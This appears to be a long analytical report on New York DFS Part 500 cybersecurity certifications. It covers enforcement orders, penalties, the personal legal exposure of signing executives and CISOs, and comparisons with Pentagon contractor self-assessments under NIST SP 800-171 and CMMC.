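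The order required Healthplex to pay $2 million and hire an independent auditor to check its MFA. Willkie (2025) reports that the amount reflects the company's cooperation and its efforts to fix the problems.

### How a missing control makes a certification false

DFS's reasoning in these cases has four steps:

1. Part 500 required the company to do something during a particular year.
2. The company didn't do it, or didn't do it for the whole year.
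3. The company certified that it complied with Part 500 for that year.
4. So the certification was false, and filing it violated section 500.17(b).

None of the steps concerns what the signer knew or how hard anyone tried to find out. Yet every certification DFS faulted in these orders dates from before the 2023 amendment, when the form still included the words "to the best of" the signer's knowledge. Those words evidently didn't stop DFS from finding violations by the companies, which paid the penalties themselves. But each company settled, so nobody has tested the reasoning in a contested hearing, where the old wording might have helped a company's defense.

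DFS called the certifications of National Securities and First Unum false. From 2022 onwards, in its orders on Carnival, EyeMed and Healthplex, it called those companies' certifications improper. DFS may not have meant anything by the change, but "improper" fits its reasoning better, because "false certification" sounds like an accusation of dishonesty and DFS had made no finding about honesty.

There is a good practical argument for not requiring proof that the executive knew the certification was false. Proving what an executive knew when signing takes emails and testimony, and a rule that punished only knowing falsehoods would favour executives who avoided asking questions. If the company is liable whenever the statement is wrong, it has a reason to check it before anyone signs.

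The counterargument is that the certification violation adds no facts beyond the underlying compliance failure. Under the 2017 rule, any company that certified compliance while falling short of any requirement automatically committed a second violation. DFS publicly advised companies with a compliance gap not to certify at all.

DFS extended this reasoning further in the case of EyeMed, a vision insurance company. According to Orrick (2022), DFS found that EyeMed's inadequate risk assessment had kept it from noticing the dangers of a shared mailbox that attackers later entered, and so its certifications for 2018 to 2021 were improper. An executive can find out whether a mailbox has MFA, but the adequacy of a risk assessment is a matter of judgement, and DFS made its judgement in 2022, after a breach had shown what the assessment missed. I expect most signers would find this much more worrying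 than the MFA cases, since a careful check in advance wouldn't necessarily have helped.

Under the 2023 amendment, a company now certifies *material* compliance, so DFS has to show that a failure was material before it can call the certification false. But the company must also base its certification on sufficient data and documentation. On a plain reading, DFS could find a violation because the evidence was insufficient, even if the company had complied.

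### What the certification adds to the penalty

DFS sets a single penalty for each order, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is for a false certification. Section 500.20(c), which lists the factors DFS must weigh, gives some idea of how a false certification could affect the amount.

A false certification can count against a company more than once when the regulator sets a penalty. The regulator considers the number of violations, and each false certification is one. It also considers how long the violations went on, which matters when a company has certified wrongly for four years in a row, and whether the company provided false or misleading information.

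When setting a penalty, DFS must consider whether the conduct was inadvertent, reckless or deliberate, and whether the company acted in good faith, so an honest mistake should reduce the penalty, though it is no defence to the violation. DFS also considers factors unrelated to the certification, such as the harm to consumers, the company's cooperation and finances, and penalties from other regulators.

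In the table, the median penalty is $3 million for the five orders with a certification finding and $1.75 million for the six without a reported one. This is very weak evidence that the finding raises the penalty, because there are only eleven orders and the companies differ in size, number of incidents and other violations.

Comparing similar cases doesn't settle the question either. National Securities paid twice as much as Residential Mortgage Services, and only National Securities had a certification violation. But National Securities also lacked MFA and had four incidents, while Residential Mortgage Services had one. Healthplex and Delta Dental are a closer match, since both are in dental insurance, had poor data disposal policies, and reported a breach months late. Healthplex also had four improper certifications and missing MFA, yet it paid $2 million while the two Delta Dental companies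 paid $2.25 million. Other differences outweighed whatever the certifications added to Healthplex's penalty.

Carnival, the cruise operator, held licences to sell insurance in New York. Clifford Chance (2022) point out that its CISO had certified compliance for three years. DFS found missing MFA, late notice to the department and inadequate training, and considered the certifications improper because of those defects, according to JD Supra's *New York DFS Penalizes Carnival Cruises*. Clifford Chance compare Carnival's $5 million penalty with the $1.25 million that 45 states together had obtained the day before for its failure to notify victims in time. The certifications may help explain the difference, but so may the other violations. Carnival also gave up its New York insurance licences, which few companies whose main business is insurance could do.

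At the low end of the scale, Order Express, a small money transmitter, paid $250,000, though DFS made no finding about its certifications. The company's exemption requires yearly revenue below $7.5 million, so the penalty was more than 3.3% of its revenue, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026). DFS said it had considered the company's cooperation, remediation, size and limited revenue, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026).

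The largest penalty connected with a faulty Part 500 certification was the $30 million paid in August 2022 by Robinhood Crypto, which trades cryptocurrency for customers. That is nearly twice the total paid by the five companies and groups with certification findings in the table, but the case is in a separate category because much of it concerned money laundering. Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto* explains that DFS found fault with both the company's transaction monitoring system and its cybersecurity program. Robinhood had filed a certification under the regulation covering each, and DFS found both certifications improper.

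The cybersecurity certification for 2019 was improper because the program did not meet all the requirements, according to LexBlog's list of violations. DFS used the same reasoning in the other cases. But the list also includes breach of a supervisory agreement with DFS, and the order doesn't divide the $30 million among the violations, so treating the full amount as the penalty for a false cybersecurity certification badly overstates that penalty.

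### How the cases came to light

Of the eleven cases in the table, eight began with a breach, two with an examination, and one with a journalist's article. All five certification findings in the table came after a breach.

Usually, attackers breach a company's systems and the company notifies DFS, sometimes late. DFS asks how they got in, finds a missing control and checks what the company certified for that year. The inquiry can also widen, as it did when National Securities' two reports led DFS to two incidents it hadn't known about.

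Examinations can uncover what companies leave out. DFS learned of six email break-ins at Rocket Mortgage only when its examiners visited in October 2021, according to LaMantia (2026), in *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties*. The oldest dated from December 2019. DFS said there were seven late notices in all, some more than a year after discovery, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026). The Robinhood case also began with an examination.

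None of these cases appears to have begun with a check of the certification itself, such as DFS picking a filing at random and asking for the records behind it. This fits the design of the form, which companies submit without evidence. DFS looked closely at companies that had suffered a breach or were due for an examination, so we can't infer from these cases how common false certifications are. A company with the same gaps but no breach or examination may have certified wrongly every year without anyone noticing.

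A company that has filed an inaccurate certification therefore has a reason not to report a breach, because the report is the most likely way to draw attention to the certification. DFS treats late notice as a violation and has penalized several companies in the table for it. Whether that is enough to make a company report depends on how likely it thinks an examiner is to discover the breach.

Enforcement is slow. National Securities settled 18 months after its first report, but DFS reached an order with Order Express nearly four years after the ransomware attack and with Rocket Mortgage five years after the examination.

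### The orders of 2026

DFS announced four settlements in 2026, and none has a reported certification finding. This may not mean that DFS has lost interest in certifications, because the evidence for that differs from case to case.

Order Express is the clearest case in which the certification was not among the violations. Data Protection Report and Orrick both list exactly three: an inadequate risk assessment, a security program that therefore had no proper basis, and a policy on software updates that covered only a few of the company's outside applications.

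Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* also describes three failures at Delta Dental. The two companies lacked adequate policies for disposing of data, their incident response plans weren't detailed enough, and they didn't notify DFS until mid-December 2023. The breach came through a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool the companies used. Pillsbury takes the case as a reminder that companies stay accountable when they rely on outside vendors.

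It is less certain whether the Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper orders involved false certifications. Insurance Journal and LaMantia don't mention certifications, but news stories about a breach affecting 14.7 million people could easily leave out that detail.

A certification may be inaccurate even if DFS does not cite the company for a certification violation. DFS found that Order Express had an inadequate risk assessment, and in 2022 the same failing was enough to make EyeMed's certifications improper. The Rocket Mortgage case resembles the National Securities case, since both involved missing MFA and incidents that the company failed to report. If Order Express or Rocket Mortgage certified compliance for the years in question, DFS could have applied the same reasoning it used against EyeMed and National Securities.

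There are several possible reasons why DFS didn't charge an improper certification. The company may not have filed a certification for the relevant year, or it may have persuaded DFS to drop the violation in negotiations. DFS may also have decided that a second violation based on the same facts wasn't worth arguing about, particularly with a company as small as Order Express. The orders don't include enough information to tell which explanation is right, and because Healthplex's four improper certifications are recent, it would be bold to conclude that DFS has changed its policy.

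The most recent certification that DFS has faulted in these orders covered calendar year 2021. Companies first certified *material* compliance, with two signatures, in April 2024, for calendar year 2023. At the pace of its recent cases, DFS might not issue an order about one of those certifications until 2027 or later. Until it does, nobody outside the department will know how large a gap must be for DFS to treat a certification of material compliance as false.

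## What does a signing executive personally risk?

An executive who signs honestly faces little risk of fines or prosecution, but knowingly signing a false certification is a crime. DFS could also try to remove a bank executive, even one who signed in good faith.

Companies paid all the penalties described so far. Web searches found no case in which the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) penalised an individual under Part 500, for a false certification or anything else. But the searches mostly returned law firms' and newspapers' accounts of the larger settlements, and could easily have missed a small case on DFS's own enforcement list. *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* attributes improper certifications to inadequate executive oversight, but the auto insurers paid the penalties. When DFS answered objections to the certification in 2016, it didn't discuss what might happen to the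 person who signed.

Self-employed brokers and others who hold their own licences are an exception, because DFS can penalise them as it would a company.

### Fines from DFS

Part 500 makes the company responsible for filing, even though two executives sign. The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) adopted an amendment with penalty factors that concern the company's conduct, history and finances. One factor is how far the board took part in the violation, but none mentions the signers. To fine a signer, DFS would have to rely on one of the three statutes the regulation is based on.

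Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 44* does not list officers among those DFS can fine. DFS can fine a bank up to $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation, and a mortgage lender or money transmitter up to $2,500. The limits rise for patterns of misconduct and for knowing violations that threaten the company's soundness. DFS must consider whether senior management participated, but that affects only what the company pays.

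The Insurance Law may apply more broadly, because Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 109* includes any "representative of the insurer", which might cover an executive who signs an insurer's certification. DFS would have to prove at a hearing that the person wilfully violated the law or a regulation, and the maximum penalty is $1,000 per offence.

The Financial Services Law sets a $5,000 fine for intentionally misrepresenting a material fact and a $1,000 fine, which doesn't require intent, for most other violations, according to the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty*. But the Banking Law and Insurance Law set the fines for anyone regulated under them, and DFS can't use that section of the Financial Services Law to add a second fine for the same act. An executive without a licence may not count as "regulated", but if the company had already paid a fine for the false certification,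 the executive would surely argue that DFS couldn't collect again.

Even if DFS won all these arguments, four false certifications at $5,000 each would cost the signer $20,000, a very small sum for most chief executives of large banks.

### Removal and dismissal

Losing the job is a much larger threat. The New York State Senate's *Removal and prohibition*, section 41 of the Banking Law, lets DFS remove an officer or director who "caused, facilitated, permitted or participated in" a company's violation of a regulation. A removal order also bars that person from working for any company the section covers, including banks, mortgage lenders and money transmitters, unless DFS gives written permission. Taking part in managing such a company without permission is a misdemeanour.

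DFS would have to prove the violation and the officer's part in it, but this ground for removal doesn't mention knowledge or intent. DFS already treats a false certification as a violation by the company, and someone who signed it has clearly participated. On a plain reading, DFS could try to remove an executive who honestly believed the certification was true. The executive could ask for a hearing and then challenge the order in court, where a judge might well find removal excessive for an innocent mistake.

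DFS can also suspend an officer for up to 180 days while the charges are pending, but only if it has a further reason, such as likely harm to depositors or the officer's wilful disregard for the company's safety.

Section 41 doesn't cover insurers, so it wouldn't have applied to the signers at EyeMed or First Unum. It also may not cover a CISO supplied by an outside vendor, who may not be an officer of the company. Maria Vullo, the former superintendent, took a broader view of DFS's powers. Freshfields' *DFS Superintendent Discusses Power to Ban Bad Actors from Financial Services* reports that she suggested the power to ban people from banking and insurance was inherent in the department's mission. She acknowledged that express legislation would be preferable, which an insurance executive could cite when contesting a ban.

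Removal orders are confidential, with narrow exceptions. DFS may therefore have removed a signer without the public knowing, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it never has.

Some signers could lose their own licence. Section 2110 of the Insurance Law lets DFS revoke the licence of an agent or broker who violates its regulations. That matters to the owner of a small agency, but most CISOs don't need such a licence to do their jobs.

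An employer can usually dismiss an executive without proving any violation. Money Laundering News describes a bank that received poor examination reports from 2014 through 2019 and then dismissed the manager and senior compliance officer of its New York branch in February 2020. That case was about money-laundering controls, but a bank could respond the same way to a bad cybersecurity examination. Dismissal doesn't always follow, however. First American promoted the manager in charge of its unrepaired weaknesses.

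### The crime of filing a false statement

New York's most relevant crime is *offering a false instrument for filing*. For the lesser offence, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 175.30*, a prosecutor must prove three things:

- the person presented a written statement to a public office
- the person knew that it contained something false
- the person knew or believed that the office would put it in its records.

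Offering a false instrument for filing in the second degree is a class A misdemeanour, with a maximum of 364 days in jail. The more serious first-degree offence, set out in the New York State Senate's *Offering a false instrument for filing in the first degree*, also requires intent to defraud the state or another public body. It is a class E felony, with a maximum of four years in prison.

*Offering a false instrument for filing* (Greenberg, 2022) lists knowledge as the first element of the crime, and it would probably be the hardest to prove. The person who signed must have known the filing was false. Healthplex had known about its email breach for months when it certified compliance for 2021, but a prosecutor would have needed evidence of what the signer knew.

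In the earlier example, an insurer's ten administrators had no MFA for six months. If nobody told the chief executive, signing the certification was no crime. If the CISO described the gap in an email in January and both executives certified in April, the email would be strong evidence of what they both knew. They could still argue that they had thought the lapse was immaterial. Because Part 500 doesn't define "material", that defence might work even if DFS disagreed with their judgement.

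The certification no longer includes the "to the best of" wording, but that matters less here because the crime requires knowledge. An executive who avoids asking questions is therefore harder to convict than one who reads the CISO's reports.

Executives at banks and other companies under the Banking Law face another possible charge. The New York State Senate's *Falsification of books, reports or statements of private bankers or corporations* makes it a felony for an officer, employee or agent to make a false entry in a company's report, or wilfully leave out a material fact, with intent to deceive the company's regulator. An outside CISO whom section 41 does not cover could count as an "agent".

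### Suits by shareholders

Shareholders could sue a signer in two main ways, both difficult. In a federal securities fraud case, investors generally have to prove that the defendant made a materially false statement, intentionally or with extreme recklessness, and that they lost money by relying on it. Reliance would be hard to prove because investors don't normally see a company's filing with DFS. They would have a better case if the executive had made the same claim in public. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused SolarWinds and its CISO of making such a claim publicly, but dropped the case in 2025.

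In a *derivative suit*, shareholders sue on the company's behalf for harm that its managers caused. If they claim a failure of oversight at a company incorporated in Delaware, as many large ones are, they have to show bad faith, such as consciously ignoring warnings, not just carelessness. DFS said in its 2023 assessment of comments, which Levine quotes, that the duty of loyalty forbids a board to consciously ignore red flags. A Delaware court held in 2023 that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight.

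The certification could help the shareholders indirectly. If the company's supporting records reached the signers, those records would prove much more than the signature alone, because they would show what the signers had been told.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the money-laundering rule

The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires two certifications, only one of which carries criminal penalties. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the company's financial reports and take responsibility for its internal controls. Patterson Belknap compared the DFS certification with this section in 2018 because both make senior people answer for a process that others run. Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own, but the SEC can bring a civil case over a false certification.

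Section 906 requires the same two officers to sign a second statement that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies this knowing that the report falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer willfully makes the false certification, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

DFS had Sarbanes-Oxley in mind when it proposed Part 504, its rule on systems for catching money laundering and sanctions violations, in December 2015. Orrick's *New York State Department of Financial Services Superintendents Regulations* (2015) describes the proposal as more demanding than Sarbanes-Oxley because it required an "unqualified" certificate that the systems were sufficient. The draft also exposed officers to possible criminal penalties for filing an "incorrect or false" certification.

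DFS dropped that sentence from the final rule in June 2016, as a comparison of the two texts in NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* confirms. The final rule also lets the board or a senior officer certify, where the draft required the chief compliance officer or an equivalent. JD Supra's *New York's New BSA/AML Rule* attributes both changes to industry comments. The industry had argued that the threat of prosecution would deter qualified people from becoming chief compliance officers. ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, had raised the same concern about criminal liability on behalf of members who work in compliance.

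Deleting the sentence did not necessarily remove the risk of prosecution. JD Supra's *NYDFS Finalizes AML/BSA Regulation* points out that the sentence had not created a new crime, and Locke Lord (2016) warned that the existing law on false filings might still apply to the certification. The word "incorrect" in the deleted sentence had made the threat sound broader than it was, because an honest error is not a crime under the false-filing law.

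| Certification | Who signs | Does the statement depend on the signer's knowledge? | Maximum prison term for a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 500 | Highest-ranking executive and CISO | Not since 2023 | 364 days if knowing, four years with intent to defraud the state |
| Part 504 | Board or senior officer | Yes | Same as Part 500 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Yes | None under this section |
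| Sarbanes-Oxley 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | No, but the crime does | 10 years if knowing, 20 if wilful |

The terms listed for the two DFS rules are those in the false-filing law, on the assumption that it applies to these certifications. The table leaves out the separate Banking Law felony.

DFS has enforced Part 504 certifications against companies, including Robinhood. Orrick's *NYDFS settles with bank for compliance failures* describes another case, in which DFS alleged that the American subsidiary of a South Korean bank had certified incorrectly. DFS had examined the bank seven times in less than ten years, but it settled with the bank, not with whoever signed the certification.

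### Who pays

In practice, the company pays the penalty, and DFS sometimes prohibits it from passing on the cost. The April 2026 Delta Dental order bars the two companies from seeking insurance reimbursement or indemnification for their penalty, or claiming a tax deduction or credit for it, according to WilmerHale's *Incident Response and Data Retention Protocols at Center of NYDFS Enforcement Action* (2026). Pillsbury reports the same terms.

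These terms cover only the companies' penalty. Part 500 has no equivalent rule for signers, and it neither requires nor forbids a company to cover their legal costs. Under general corporate law, New York and Delaware both allow a company to indemnify officers who acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think they were breaking the law. An honest signer can therefore hope that the company will pay for a defence. A signer who knowingly lied probably can't count on that, and a company can't take on anyone's prison sentence or ban from banking.

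The CISO may be less well protected than the chief executive. Directors' and officers' insurance covers the people the policy defines as insured, which doesn't always include the CISO. A CISO from an outside vendor may have only the protection in the vendor's contract. In-house and vendor CISOs would both be wise to check their coverage before the certification is due in April.

### The dispute over the CISO's signature

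Supporters of the second signature argue that it gives the CISO leverage. A company can't file a valid certification without the CISO's signature, so a CISO who wants money for multi-factor authentication can refuse to sign until the company pays for it. The chief executive can't avoid this by filing an acknowledgment of noncompliance alone, because that form also needs both signatures. If the two can't agree on either form, the company misses the deadline, which is itself a violation.

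This leverage depends on what happens to a CISO who refuses to sign. Part 500 doesn't stop the company from replacing them. New York's Labor Law forbids retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal, but suing after being fired is much worse than keeping the job.

The signature also gives the CISO a reason to put budget requests and refusals in writing. If the CISO writes in a memo that the company can't secure its administrators' accounts without more money, the chief executive will find it hard to claim ignorance later. But the memo is equally good evidence of what the CISO knew, and it could help convict the CISO if the company turns down the request and the CISO certifies anyway. It protects the CISO only if the CISO then insists on filing an acknowledgment of noncompliance instead.

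Critics reply that the rule makes the CISO answer for spending that someone else controls. DFS came close to meeting this objection in its June 2023 draft, which defined a CISO as someone with "adequate authority", including the ability to direct sufficient resources to the program, according to JD Supra. When a commenter challenged similar wording in the earlier draft, DFS replied, in a passage that Levine quotes, that the wording didn't mean a "blank check", because the CISO would still go through the company's normal budget process. It added that even a highly experienced CISO would be ineffective without enough staff and tools.

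The final rule dropped the language about the CISO's authority but still requires the CISO to sign the certification. The board must confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources, so the CISO has to ask management for them. The critics seem to be right on this point. DFS itself had recognised the problem in the Robinhood case, when it criticised the company for giving its chief compliance officer too little influence over staffing and resources.

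Critics also warn that personal liability will drive good people away from the job. The compliance officers' lobby said the same about Part 504, but DFS removed the explicit criminal threat before anyone could see whether the lobby was right. A CISO who tells the truth has little reason to fear prosecution under Part 500. But a CISO at a bank might reasonably worry about section 41, which could end a banking career without proof of dishonesty. Even a CISO who is never charged may need to hire a lawyer.

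## Do signed security statements make organisations more secure?

Nobody has shown that signed security statements make organisations more secure. Web searches found no study comparing companies under Part 500 with similar companies outside it on breaches, security spending or the use of MFA. The most useful evidence comes from American defence contractors. Auditors and prosecutors have checked some of their security claims, and many of those were wrong. There is much less evidence on whether making a claim leads a company to improve its security.

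### Why it is hard to measure the effect of Part 500

The nearest research is on breach notification laws, which require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data. American states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states before and after adoption. They found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. This result doesn't apply directly to Part 500, because a notification law doesn't have to require specific security controls or a yearly signature. Still, it suggests that a legal duty may not improve security even when it seems likely to.

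*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), which also studies these laws, cites earlier work that found companies improved their security after learning about their own vulnerabilities. The certification might work the same way. To sign honestly, a chief executive has to ask for evidence, and the staff who collect it may discover accounts without MFA. In that case the search improves security, and a company could search without anyone signing, so the signature would help only by making the search more likely or more thorough.

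Researchers could compare insurers licensed in New York with similar insurers licensed only in other states, but they would be measuring the effect of the whole regulation, including its controls, breach reports and penalties, not just the signature.

The timing doesn't help to separate the effects of these duties. Winston & Strawn's *New Cybersecurity Obligations for New York Financial Services* lists MFA, penetration tests, risk assessments and staff training among the requirements that took effect on 1 March 2018, a year after the rule itself. The first certifications were due two weeks earlier. If covered companies became safer that year, the cause could have been MFA, fear of a fine, the signature or all three.

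Breach counts are also a poor measure, because the rule changed how many breaches companies report. Suppose 100 companies have a breach each year and 30 of them tell the regulator. A new rule reduces the number of breaches to 80 but makes 60 companies report them. Reported breaches have doubled, although actual breaches have fallen by a fifth.

Small companies with the limited exemption also have to make the yearly filing, so economists can't isolate the signature's effect by comparing companies just above and just below the size limit, as they often do to get around such problems. Under the original limit of ten people, comparing a company of nine with a company of eleven could show only what the extra controls achieved.

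### What DFS still finds after eight years

For its September 2026 letter about risk assessments, DFS drew on examinations, investigations and interviews with companies' staff, according to Mondaq. Many of the weaknesses it lists are basic:

- Companies have outdated lists of their systems, or don't know where they store sensitive data.
- They leave vendors and cloud services out of the assessment.
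- They don't test whether their existing controls work, or separate the risk before those controls from the risk that remains.
- Nobody is responsible for particular risks, and nobody updates the assessment after a major change.

WilmerHale adds that some assessments miss single points of failure and the risk of many services depending on the same supplier. DFS says the letter creates no new requirements, so the letter describes failures to do what DFS thinks companies should already have been doing.

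By then, companies had filed certifications in nine successive years, and the duty to assess risks is almost as old as the first filing. The yearly signature hasn't eliminated poor risk assessments. It may have made them rarer, but we can't tell from the published summaries of the letter, which don't give the share of companies with each weakness, now or in 2018. The summaries also omit whether the companies had certified compliance or acknowledged noncompliance. An incomplete list of systems doesn't prove that an older certification was false, because the specific duty to keep a complete inventory began only in November 2025.

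DFS has the data to match each company's April filing to the results of its next examination and publish how often examiners disagreed with a certification. It could also publish how many companies file acknowledgments each year. Neither figure appears to be public.

The enforcement cases are weaker evidence than the letter because nearly all of them began with a breach. If the certification led 900 out of 1,000 companies to install missing MFA, while the other 100 signed without checking, intruders would get into some of the 100 and DFS would penalise those companies for false certifications. If the certification had no effect, DFS would still find breached companies with missing MFA and false certifications. A reader of its orders could not easily tell the two situations apart.

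The cases show that a company can certify for several years without finding or fixing a serious gap. But a company that found a gap in March and fixed it because someone had to sign in April is unlikely to appear in a DFS order.

### Defence contractors before anyone asked for a score

The Pentagon's experience is more informative because auditors looked at some contractors that had not been chosen because of a known breach. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements since 2016. The requirements come from the federal standard NIST SP 800-171 and include MFA. At first, contractors simply agreed to them in their contracts.

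In 2018 the defence secretary asked the DoD's inspector general to check whether contractors were keeping that promise. The inspector general's office published the results in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17, mostly because the contract had expired or the contractor held no relevant information on its own systems, and added one from an earlier audit, for a total of ten. At one of the ten, they looked only at how it had handled a security incident.

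The other nine had all agreed to the standard in a contract, and the auditors found weaknesses at every one. Seven didn't enforce MFA, seven didn't enforce strong passwords, and six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities. The MFA count may be too low, because the audit's detailed account lists nine contractors that lacked it on at least some workstations.

A system administrator at one contractor said MFA was a financial hardship for small businesses and believed it wasn't standard for them. An official at another thought strong locks on the building made MFA unnecessary. Both knew about the requirement but had decided they could do without it, at least for the time being. Nobody at the Pentagon had checked their security, and its contracting offices had no process for doing so before or after they awarded a contract. The offices often didn't know which contractors held sensitive information.

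One contractor set up multi-factor authentication while the auditors were still at work, and sent them a screenshot to prove it. This is a single case, but it is direct evidence that an outside check changed behaviour.

The sample was tiny, and the way the auditors chose it doesn't allow an estimate of the rate for all contractors. A separate 2019 analysis published by Inside Cybersecurity had a similar result. It used outside assessments of contractors that knew about the requirements and wanted to meet them. None had met all of them, and on average they had implemented 39% of the controls.

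Both sets of findings concern promises in contracts. The contractors did not yet have to report how well they were doing, so the findings show how little a general promise achieved when nobody checked it. They don't show what a specific, dated statement would have achieved.

### The contractor that reported 104

The Pentagon began requiring specific statements from contractors on 30 November 2020, when a new rule made them score themselves against NIST SP 800-171 and post the score in a government database. The rule applied only to new and extended contracts, as the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* pointed out, so many contractors did not have to post a score right away.

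A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how important the requirement is. The lowest possible score is −203.

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. It had lost 252 of a possible 313 points, while its own score implied a loss of six. MORSECORP corrected the score only in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It admitted these facts in a settlement in March 2025 and paid $4.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

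The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly bill the government on false grounds. The act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, sued both the company and its chief executive this way, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. His share was $851,000. Part 500 offers no such reward, so a bank employee who knows that a certification is false has less reason to report it.

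MORSECORP should have corrected its false score after the consultant's assessment, but the consultant reported to the company, which did nothing about the score for eleven months. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls the settlement the first under the act based on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment. An outside check is much less useful to a regulator if the company can keep the result to itself. DFS has the same problem with the independent audits required of the largest covered entities, because a company that certifies sends no evidence with the form.

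MORSECORP's was the ninth cybersecurity settlement under an initiative that the Justice Department began in 2021, and the two largest were $11 million each, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Kiteworks, a security vendor, reports that LOGZONE, a contractor that had given itself a perfect score of 110, settled for $507,144 in June 2026.

These cases have the same weakness as the DFS orders, because they start with a whistleblower or an investigation. The government's own assessments of companies are a better guide to the typical contractor. According to PubKGroup, John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency said that only 25% of the companies it had assessed over the last few years complied with the standard. In November 2022, David McKeown, a senior Pentagon technology official, also said that most vendors failed, and that only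 about 1% of contractors used the Pentagon's free security help (Government Executive, *Contractors' Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities*, 2022).

The 25% figure may make the problem look worse than it is. A contractor that meets 109 of the 110 requirements still counts as non-compliant, and the agency may have picked companies it was worried about. The figure also doesn't show how many of the failing companies had reported a false score, because a contractor could honestly report a low one.

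### Are the scores getting better?

The reported scores have improved a great deal. In a yearly survey by Merrill Research, the average score was −25 in 2022, −15 in 2023 and −12 in 2024, according to MeriTalk. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) puts the average at +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026. Over the last year, however, contractors became less confident that their scores were accurate. Two-thirds of those that had submitted a score in 2026 were very or extremely confident in it, and the median contractor thought it was 70% ready for an official review, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

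This has at least two possible explanations. Contractors may have been fixing their systems because they expected outside assessors soon, which would explain the higher scores, and learning how demanding the standard is, which would explain the lower confidence. Or they may have been reporting higher scores to keep their contracts, while having some doubts that the scores were true. The survey's results fit either explanation, since they rely on contractors' own answers. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, is a consulting firm that helps contractors comply, so it has an interest in the finding that they aren't ready.

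Even on the optimistic reading, the improvement isn't good evidence that self-reporting works on its own. Contractors had been reporting scores for years while the average stayed below zero. The large jump came as the Pentagon prepared to send in outside assessors.

### Outside assessments, and their suspension

The Pentagon responded to the 2019 audit with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program for verifying contractors' claims. Besides assessments, CMMC requires a signed statement each year that the company continues to comply. Under the contract rule that took effect in November 2025, an "affirming official" makes this statement, and subcontractors must submit one too (Federal Register, 2025). The yearly statement makes CMMC the closest federal equivalent of the DFS certification.

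How much checking supports the statement depends on the information the contractor handles. The table combines the plan GAO describes with the rules now in force.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Planned check | Check since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessor every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
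| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Outside assessor for Level 2, then government assessors every three years | Suspended |

The last column exists because the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the outside assessments at Level 2 on 13 July 2026. They were to become a general condition of new contracts on 10 November. The department kept the self-assessments, the yearly affirmations and some assessments by government staff. It also told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*.

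The stated reason was cost. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, on "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* reports that the Small Business Administration put the cost for some companies at close to $600,000. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing on 18 November that he had received a quote of just under $200,000.

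That quote covered preparation and repairs as well as the assessment. The Pentagon estimated that the assessments alone would cost from about $4,000 to $118,000. Much of the larger sums is therefore the cost of meeting requirements contractors had already agreed to, and a company that had told the truth about its security would already have paid part of it. I don't think this fully answers the complaint, though, because $118,000 is still a lot of money for a company with five employees.

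The suspension was still in force at the November hearing. By then, a task force had proposed several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The task force and the small companies both concluded that clearer labelling of sensitive information would do most to reduce the number of companies that need the expensive protections. The department had also asked industry how to make better use of "self-attestation", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, so it may rely on contractors' own statements for longer than it originally planned.

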